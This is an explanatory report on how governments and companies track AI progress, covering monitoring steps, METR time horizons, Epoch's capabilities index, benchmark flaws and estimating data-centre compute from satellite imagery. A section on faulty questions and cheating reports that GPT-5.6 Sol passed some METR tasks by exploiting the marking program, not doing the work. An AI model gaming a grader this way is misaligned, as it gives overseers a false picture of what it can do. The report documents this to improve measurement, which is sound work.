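# How governments and companies keep track of AI progress, and what past failures to track technology show

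## What it means to keep track of a technology

Keeping track of AI progress means finding out what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing, early enough to act on it. Governments do it to prepare laws, defences and budgets. Companies do it to plan products, and AI developers also do it to judge whether their own systems are becoming dangerous. Most tracking focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which come from a few developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

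Governments already do similar work in other fields. Statisticians condense thousands of prices into one inflation figure, and health officials ran COVID-19 dashboards during the pandemic. *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, presents both as examples for the UK government to follow in monitoring AI. But a price collector can read the labels in a shop, while outsiders can try an unreleased AI model only if its developer agrees. In that respect, tracking AI is more like assessing a rival country's weapons programme or a competitor's laboratory, and past assessments of those are the closest evidence of how well governments and companies do this kind of work.

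### Five steps and one example

Keeping track of a technology has five steps: observe, gain access to what is not public, forecast, warn, and decide. In an invented example, a company is training a model that will turn out to be good at breaking into computer systems. A small government team has to find out how good it is and when a much better one will follow.

The team starts with public information. The company has leased a large data centre and is advertising for security specialists. Its current public model solves 60% of a hacking benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks used to score and compare AI systems. The data centre is a leading indicator, a measurement that tends to change before the outcome of interest does, because the chips have to run for some time before there is a model to test. But the team cannot tell from the data centre alone whether that model will be good at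 hacking.

In January the company finishes the model and its own engineers start using it. The public will get it in May. The team now needs access, and in this example it has an agreement that lets it run an evaluation (a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves) immediately. The model succeeds half the time at break-ins that would take a skilled human eight hours. Its predecessor, which the team tested six months earlier, succeeded half the time at break-ins that would take two hours.

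The team then projects the trend forward. Going from two hours to eight in six months is two doublings, so the doubling time is three months. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a company or government has said it will act. The government has set one at 40 hours, or one working week. Getting from eight hours to 40 takes about 2.3 doublings, so the trend would reach the threshold in seven months, in August. If the true doubling time were six months, it would reach the threshold in March of the following year. The team should not be very confident about August, because it has only two data points and a line fits any two points perfectly.

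The same arithmetic shows why early access matters. If the team had no agreement and could test each model only on its release, four months after the company began to use it, the team would find the same doubling time but put the crossing in December. That is a fair estimate of when the public would get such a model. By then, the company would already have been using it for four months, during which it could have been stolen or caused damage itself.

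To warn, the team has to tell someone with the power to act what is likely to happen, by when, and how sure it is. Keeping an accurate chart on its own server is not enough. For example, the team might tell the ministry in charge of hospital computer networks that there is a 60% chance that a model able to do a week of skilled intrusion work will exist by August.

The minister now has to decide whether to order hospitals to patch their software, ask the company to give defenders the model first, or wait for another measurement. In principle, the threshold has already settled most of this, but AI thresholds are hard to set. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that nobody has a good way to translate benchmark results into a level of risk, which makes it even harder to set clear red lines. It can also be unclear who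 decides. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes recent US agreements with AI companies for not specifying which agency judges compliance or at what point a company has failed to comply.

### Why AI is hard to see from outside

The four months between internal use and release in the example are plausible. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported six months of safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A later revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) lists Anthropic's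 Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as other models that employees appear to have used before public release.

By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI apparently had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026) reported this for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and added that people inside both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal permanently. Her sources are unnamed, so readers have to take the size of the gap on trust. The existence of a gap is easier to accept, because an unreleased OpenAI model had already helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

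*AI Researchers' Views* asked interviewees whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, and interviewees also named sales revenue, leaks and the industry's habit of boasting as pressures against secrecy. One suggested that a company might keep its largest model internal and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. Outsiders who tested the cheaper models would then learn little about the largest one.

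The companies also hold the evidence. A drug maker must give the US Food and Drug Administration its trial protocols and results before and during testing, long before patients can buy the drug. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) makes this comparison and finds that governments generally lack even basic information about how AI companies use their own models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it), citing competition and safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, gets access to them before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

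Companies have reasons for secrecy beyond embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues, who want much more disclosure, concede that figures on how a company divides its computing power could alert competitors to a new training run well before release and push them to automate their own research faster. They propose that companies publish summaries and give the details to regulators and auditors in confidence. That seems workable, but the public, and any government without such an arrangement, would see only the summaries.

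Tests also become less useful as systems improve. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. In the invented case, if the next model scores 97% on the hacking benchmark, the model after that can gain at most three points, however much better it is at hacking. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report the scores of internal models on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of research and software engineering, at every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They acknowledge in a footnote that both tests may be nearing saturation for the most capable models. Scores can also overstate ability. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that if test questions get into the training data, a system can score high without having the general skill.

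### The case for standing government measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, argued that governments should measure AI continuously and largely in-house. Much later work on monitoring builds on their proposal, which was shaped by the fact that most of the evidence about AI was still public. They objected that governments learned about AI by convening experts, a method they called "too ad-hoc and slow". Facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard, although researchers had been working openly on the underlying techniques for over a decade.

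They distinguished measurement, which is gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which is repeating the measurement to detect change. In the hacking example, the eight-hour result is a measurement, and the series from two hours to eight is the start of monitoring.

They wanted governments to measure both the AI systems already in use and new capabilities. For systems in use, their model was a 2019 study in which the US standards agency NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. They wanted a continuous stream of such results. Governments could follow new capabilities through published papers, benchmark scores and the inputs to AI development, such as computing power, data and funding. They thought inputs could sometimes give earlier "warning signs" than performance,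 which is the argument for leading indicators. They also suggested comparing trends. If AI for attacking computer systems were advancing much faster than AI for defending them, a government could put money into defence. The pilot projects they listed were modest: competitions that test progress in one field, a national record of harms, counts of AI systems by economic sector, and a tally of who controls the chips and the talent.

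Under the proposal, according to a footnote, governments would look only at what was commercially available and would not seek "privileged access to internal IP", though companies might share confidential information about security threats. In the terms used above, this is a plan for observing that mostly leaves out the access step. That was defensible when the field published nearly everything, but it is the part of the proposal that has dated most. Two years later, after GPT-4, the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK government to request notice of large training runs. It also suggested a legal duty to disclose the information for systems above a certain risk threshold if companies did not volunteer it.

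Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue that tests before release cannot fully predict a system's effects, partly because people later connect it to other tools that extend what it can do. They also describe a trade-off between voluntary and mandatory reporting. Voluntary reporting is flexible but depends on goodwill, so governments hear most from the companies most willing to share information. Mandatory reporting covers everyone, but it usually requires a law and officials who know enough to ask for the right information.

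Much of the 2021 list now exists, a large part of it outside government. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about their use of AI, and the EU AI Act provides for reports on serious incidents. Stanford University's annual AI Index covers research activity and benchmark scores. Epoch, a non-profit, keeps a database of the computing power, data and cost behind large models, and another non-profit runs a database of AI incidents. The Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed these trackers in 2023 and found that annual reports become outdated quickly and that Epoch will miss unreleased models because it relies on what developers publish. Direct testing by governments has gone further than Whittlestone and Clark asked, since AISI gets models that customers cannot buy. The US counterpart, CAISSI, has about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI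 safety are reporting*. A US duty to report on AI research automation, the use of AI systems to develop AI systems, was still only an advocacy group's proposal in October 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between governments and companies would widen, surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and private interests would pay for measurement that suited them. Governments did act, so what followed is not a clean test of these predictions. But the knowledge gap has plainly not closed, and there are some signs that the last prediction is coming true. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, the first outside firm it has invited to examine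 its safety practices, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

### Four ways monitoring fails

Monitoring can result in a miss (a real change that nobody warned of) or a false alarm (a warning of a change that did not come). Sorting failures by where in the five steps they started is more useful for finding out what to repair, and it gives four kinds of failure.

Sometimes the people tracking a technology have no access to it. In that case, the team in the example never gets to run its January test and learns about the model in May with everyone else. *The Closing Window* warns that, at the extreme, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

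Sometimes people tracking a technology have good data but make the wrong projection. For example, a team might assume a doubling time of six months and tell a minister to expect a dangerous capability in March, when it actually arrives the August before. People also err in the other direction. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2021 analysis of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which found that users had tended to expect AI developments sooner than they came.

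A correct warning can also change nothing. A ministry might receive a letter in January about a flaw in hospital software and file it, and in August the hospitals are still running the unpatched software. A hospital that then loses its records is no better off than if the flaw had been missed. Whittlestone and Clark saw this as the natural way for their own proposal to fail, with a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". To avoid this, they proposed starting from decisions that officials already had to make.

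Tracking can also produce a false alarm. Suppose the hospitals cancel a week of operations to replace their systems, and then progress stalls at twelve hours. The operations were cancelled unnecessarily, and officials take the next warning less seriously.

Guarding against misses tends to produce false alarms. If the government lowers its threshold from 40 hours to 20, the projected crossing moves from August to May, which gives it three more months to prepare. But it would also act on trends that would have stalled between 20 and 40 hours. No threshold removes both errors, and where to set it depends on how much harm a successful attack would do compared with a week of cancelled operations.

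### Why famous failures mislead

People who look to history for guidance first find cases that are famous because something went wrong, such as Kodak and digital photography. They rarely hear about firms that saw a change coming and adapted successfully.

Monitoring can look much less reliable than it is when historians write more about failures than successes. Suppose, for illustration, that officials make 200 judgements about new technologies and get 20 wrong. Historians write books about 15 of the 20 failures and three of the 180 successes. Someone who reads all 18 books would conclude that monitoring fails 83% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. Records of AI incidents have a similar bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects the AI Incident Database, which depends on news stories and user reports, to over-represent high-profile failures and under-represent small, widespread ones.

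Successes are also hard to recognise. If the hospitals patch in time and no attack gets through, the warning looks like a false alarm to outsiders, and some of history's supposed false alarms may have been successes of this kind. So a historical case can show how a failure happened, what people knew at the time and which step failed, but not how often that step fails. Estimating that requires a set of judgements collected before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as every answer a forecasting panel gave, including those to uninteresting questions.

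## Measuring what AI systems can do

The eight hours in the hacking example are a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in 2025, and its chart of time horizons against release dates is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. People who have never looked at a benchmark can understand hours. Hours also have no upper limit, so a time horizon can keep rising after a percentage score would have stopped at 100.

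### How METR gets a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks in its test. Time Horizon 1.1, the version introduced in January 2026, contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. Software engineers typically make about four attempts per task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (an average on a logarithmic scale, which limits the effect of one very slow engineer). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for 29% of the tasks METR instead used an expert's value for the completion time, for example because too few people had succeeded.

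The AI system then gets the same instructions and works alone. It attempts each task several times because its output varies from run to run. METR records whether each run succeeded and ignores how long it took. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take people five hours, but it may need only minutes for them. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

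Next, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. It assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the odds of success by the same proportion, whether the task grows from ten minutes to 20 or from five hours to ten. For a model that succeeds with probability p at tasks of length t, the formula is:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, α reflects how good the model is overall and β how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both from the data for each model, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. At 50% the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂(t) equals α/β.

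Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, makes a good worked example. On METR's original set of tasks it had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and ln(4) is 1.386. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings. So β is 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.405, and α is 0.405 × log₂(289), or about 3.31. With that β, every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The whole curve follows from these two numbers:

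| Task length for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Taken literally, the curve implies that the model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks and 22% of week-long ones. The week-long figure is an extrapolation, since few of the tasks were anywhere near that long. Which part of the curve matters depends on the use. A hospital that wants a model to maintain its records needs high reliability, while 22% may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times.

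The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it updates the chart, gives no 99% figures. If one task in every hundred were faulty, even a perfect model could not score above 99%, so a 99% figure would depend mostly on the quality of the test.

The Decoder pointed out that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as for older models, and concluded that the model had improved mainly on longer tasks. That may be partly an effect of the method. METR fits a separate slope, β, for each model, so a few odd results can change the slope and move the 80% horizon a long way. A later METR research note used one β for all models. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50%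 horizon, so a model can't improve on one without improving on the other.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that the difficulty of tasks for AI mostly rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time they take people. The exception is between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Lengthening the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 had one of about 40 minutes at the end of 2024, so METR's chart probably overstates the progress between them. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth is exponential.

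### How the fitting window changes the forecast

METR plots each record-setting model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and draws a straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. In the original paper, METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that progress might have accelerated in 2024. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

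When METR (2026) moved to its larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for the same models changed. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, to 320 minutes, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The choice of starting year matters even more. Using the same January data, METR got a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the full series since 2019. Projecting Opus 4.5's 320 minutes forward by one year gives very different results:

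| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Horizon after a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 92 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |

That is the difference between about two and a half working days and more than two working weeks. If a government had set its threshold at 40 hours, as in the hacking example, the trend would cross it after about eight and a half months, a little over a year, or 19 months.

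No statistical rule determines which window to use. A short window picks up a real change sooner but relies on a handful of models, while a long one averages over systems that developers trained in quite different ways. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the long run. People who relied mostly on the long-run figure then made poor forecasts. Cotra, who works at METR, had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by March, when she called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). One surprise does not prove that the shortest window is best, but an official can learn very little from a single doubling time without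 its window and would do better to ask for all three rows of the table.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for the horizons. If all of METR's engineers had been half as fast as typical ones, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reran the calculation with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individual engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

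ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger engineers on the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would be longer than measured, and progress would be faster than the chart suggests. METR would have to release more data to settle this.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, the non-profit that keeps the database of large models, instead combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty at the same time. It combines them because no single benchmark works for the whole period since 2023. A test that separated that year's models is now saturated, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on one that separates today's models.

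Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index of the same type. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%.

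Suppose an old model takes only an easy test and scores 50%. A new model takes only a hard test and scores 73%. A third model takes both and scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If a = 1, a model that scores 50% is level with the test, one that scores 73% is one unit above it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it. The third model is two units above the easy test and level with the hard one, so the hard test is two units harder. The new model is one unit above the hard test, so it is three units above the old model, although the two never took the same test.

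The weak point is the model that connects the tests. If its developer had trained it on the easy test's questions, inflating its 88% score, the hard test would look harder than it is, and every model that took only the hard test would look more capable than it is. The real index has many such connections, so one inflated score distorts the results less, but more connections will not correct the error if developers generally train towards the older benchmarks.

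METR's formula has the same form as Epoch's, but it uses the logarithm of the time a task takes people instead of the task's difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian describe the trade-off between the two methods. METR's gives a result in hours, but it requires tasks that people have been timed on. Epoch's works with almost any benchmark, but its result is in points that have no meaning outside the index. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

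In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The order depends on the subject. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable on software engineering, 164 to 167. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were tied for the lead on the index, the blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195*.

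Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report in the Russian trade press, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's own version has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

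ECI points convert roughly into hours. According to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points among the models that METR has tested. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because both measures rely heavily on programming.

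### Whether progress has sped up

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether AI progress had accelerated, using four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, the mathematics index, and a similar index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It compared eight curves on each metric. The slowest was a straight line, which for METR's horizon already means exponential growth. The fastest was a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

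A flexible curve can fit almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early models and measured its error on the later ones, then added one more model to the early set and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their error over the six months after the early set. It prepared the data in four ways, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and the conclusions held in all four.

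Three metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor across them was two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models were better from the start and have since improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI warns that the label "reasoning model" covers several changes that came within a few months of each other, including more computing power spent on each answer and more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for correct results).

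Two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then held its new pace. A quadratic curve or a hyperbola would mean that progress is still accelerating, which leaves governments much less time. Epoch could not rule out continued acceleration, because several such curves also predicted well on individual metrics. Most of the growth in METR's series before reasoning models took place between two and 30 minutes, in Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch, where gains came easily. The series may therefore understate how much progress has sped up since.

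WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in speed hard to detect. On the three metrics that accelerated, a computer can check the answers, which also makes the tasks easy to train on. So the evidence for faster progress in programming and mathematics is good, but we can't infer much from it about work that is harder to check.

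### When models outgrow the tests

The S-shaped curve in Epoch's formula also explains why a single benchmark is a poor guide to the speed of progress. Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every six months. Its scores on a fixed test might then run 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone watching only this test would see progress start slowly, speed up and then level off, even though the model's ability rose at a constant rate.

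Scores on some benchmarks have risen quickly. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, went from 4.4% to about 72% in the year before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, according to TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*. In October 2025 the best systems still answered only about a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days. That figure comes from *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, in which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an extra edition of the International AI Safety Report because one a year was no longer enough.

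When Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in a corrected version and then the last one, and Epoch declared the section saturated, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the best AI score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, got the September score by testing GPT-6 Astra with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory. With a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models, but 99.9% may be more useful for judging what the model can do when its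 maker sets it up well.

METR's test has a similar problem. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated that model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. David Rein, who works at METR, insisted it was no exaggeration to call the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). Cotra adds that METR most often had to guess how long a person would need for the longest tasks.

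The problem predates Opus 4.6. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more could move a model's horizon noticeably. Most of the 14 tasks were hacking exercises and machine-learning tasks, which AI companies train their models for anyway. A company could do well without cheating, but its model's horizon might then be a poor measure of how well the model does other kinds of software work. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

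### Faulty questions and cheating

A benchmark can also stop being useful before any model gets a perfect score, because some of its questions are wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those are at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct fix every time could lose about 16 points. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. A score of 85% could therefore come from a model that solves nearly everything or from one that remembers some of the expected answers. Epoch also had to correct FrontierMath, and its June 2026 version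 addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Faulty questions do little harm to a benchmark while scores are low, as when the best model solves 20% of the questions and a sixth of all questions have faulty tests. When scores are near the top, faulty questions can account for most of the remaining failures, so the benchmark becomes less reliable as the models become more important to measure.

Cheating is harder to correct for. A program marks METR's tasks, so a model can sometimes pass by exploiting that program instead of doing the work. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

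Counting the model's cheating as success would be wrong, because it did not do the work. But counting every such run as a failure probably underrates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks if it had found no shortcut. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a far larger gap than between the projections for different fitting windows. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust. More capable models are likely to find more shortcuts, so the problem will probably get worse unless test designers get better at closing them.

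### How far scores carry over to real work

Even a flawless benchmark measures only tasks that someone could write down in advance and mark automatically. Lee points out that real work often involves tasks that depend on other tasks and people, goals that change along the way, and colleagues who may disagree about whether the result is good. METR notes on its own page that models do worse when someone judges their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

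Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This result deserves some weight because an organisation that publishes an index has little reason to play down what the top scorers can do, though it covers only one employer's work.

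Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that time horizons are shorter than benchmarks indicate. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Applying METR's formula to these rates, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam also calculates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and concludes that the famous charts are wrong.

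That conclusion seems too strong. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist may be up to ten times faster at the same task. If company staff judge a task's length by their own speed, this could explain much of the gap. OpenAI also warns that employees may hand over different tasks as the models improve, so the change over time is hard to interpret. Still, a factor of three or four would remain, and a reader who assumed a benchmark horizon applied to office work would be badly misled.

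METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and tries to address several of these problems by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

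The new tasks also have drawbacks. METR had to estimate how long people would need for the longest ones, so they still involve the guesswork that Cotra described. The open-ended tasks are harder to pass by exploiting a marking program, but METR's researchers have to read and grade the evaluations that models write, which takes skilled people's time with every new model.

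## Tracking computing power, money and use

METR can test a model only once it exists, and usually only with the developer's help. The data centre where the developer trains it is visible in satellite images long before that, and the companies that pay for data centres report their spending every quarter. After release, outsiders can also track sales, prices and users. None of this information directly measures what a model can do, but some of it is available before any test score.

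### Estimating a data centre from its cooling towers

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment around a data centre shows roughly how much power its chips can draw. Epoch AI uses this to estimate the capacity of sites whose owners publish little, according to its *Methodology*. Its analysts find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They tell data centres from warehouses by looking for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Then they count and measure the fans.

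One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The analysts used a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to calculate that the towers could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute through the towers. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, which gives 211.7 megawatts.

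Most estimates are harder to check, so the analysts combine several kinds of evidence. In the United States, diesel generators need air-quality permits, and the applications often list how many generators a site will have and how powerful they are. Together, the generators can usually meet the site's peak demand. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147.

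Analysts estimate how many chips a site has by dividing its power by what one chip and its share of the server need. If they don't know which chips the site uses, they infer it from what the owner bought in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 237 megawatts and the cost of the whole site, including buildings and land, at $9 billion. The site has about the same computing power as 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the common unit for such comparisons. By late 2028, Epoch expects the site's power to grow by two thirds and its computing power to grow four and a half times, because newer chips do more work per watt, so tracking electricity alone would miss most of the growth in computing power.

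Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. That may be optimistic for new sites, because the analysts tuned the cooling model on some of the data they used to check it. They have also made larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside.

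The database covers an estimated 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The analysts often don't know which AI company rents the chips at a listed site. A government could buy a second opinion from SemiAnalysis, which sells its own data-centre model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

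### From chips to training compute

An outsider who knows the chips can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in the 8-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. Suppose Google used the whole Omaha site for one training run of 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, at 40% utilisation:

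199,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

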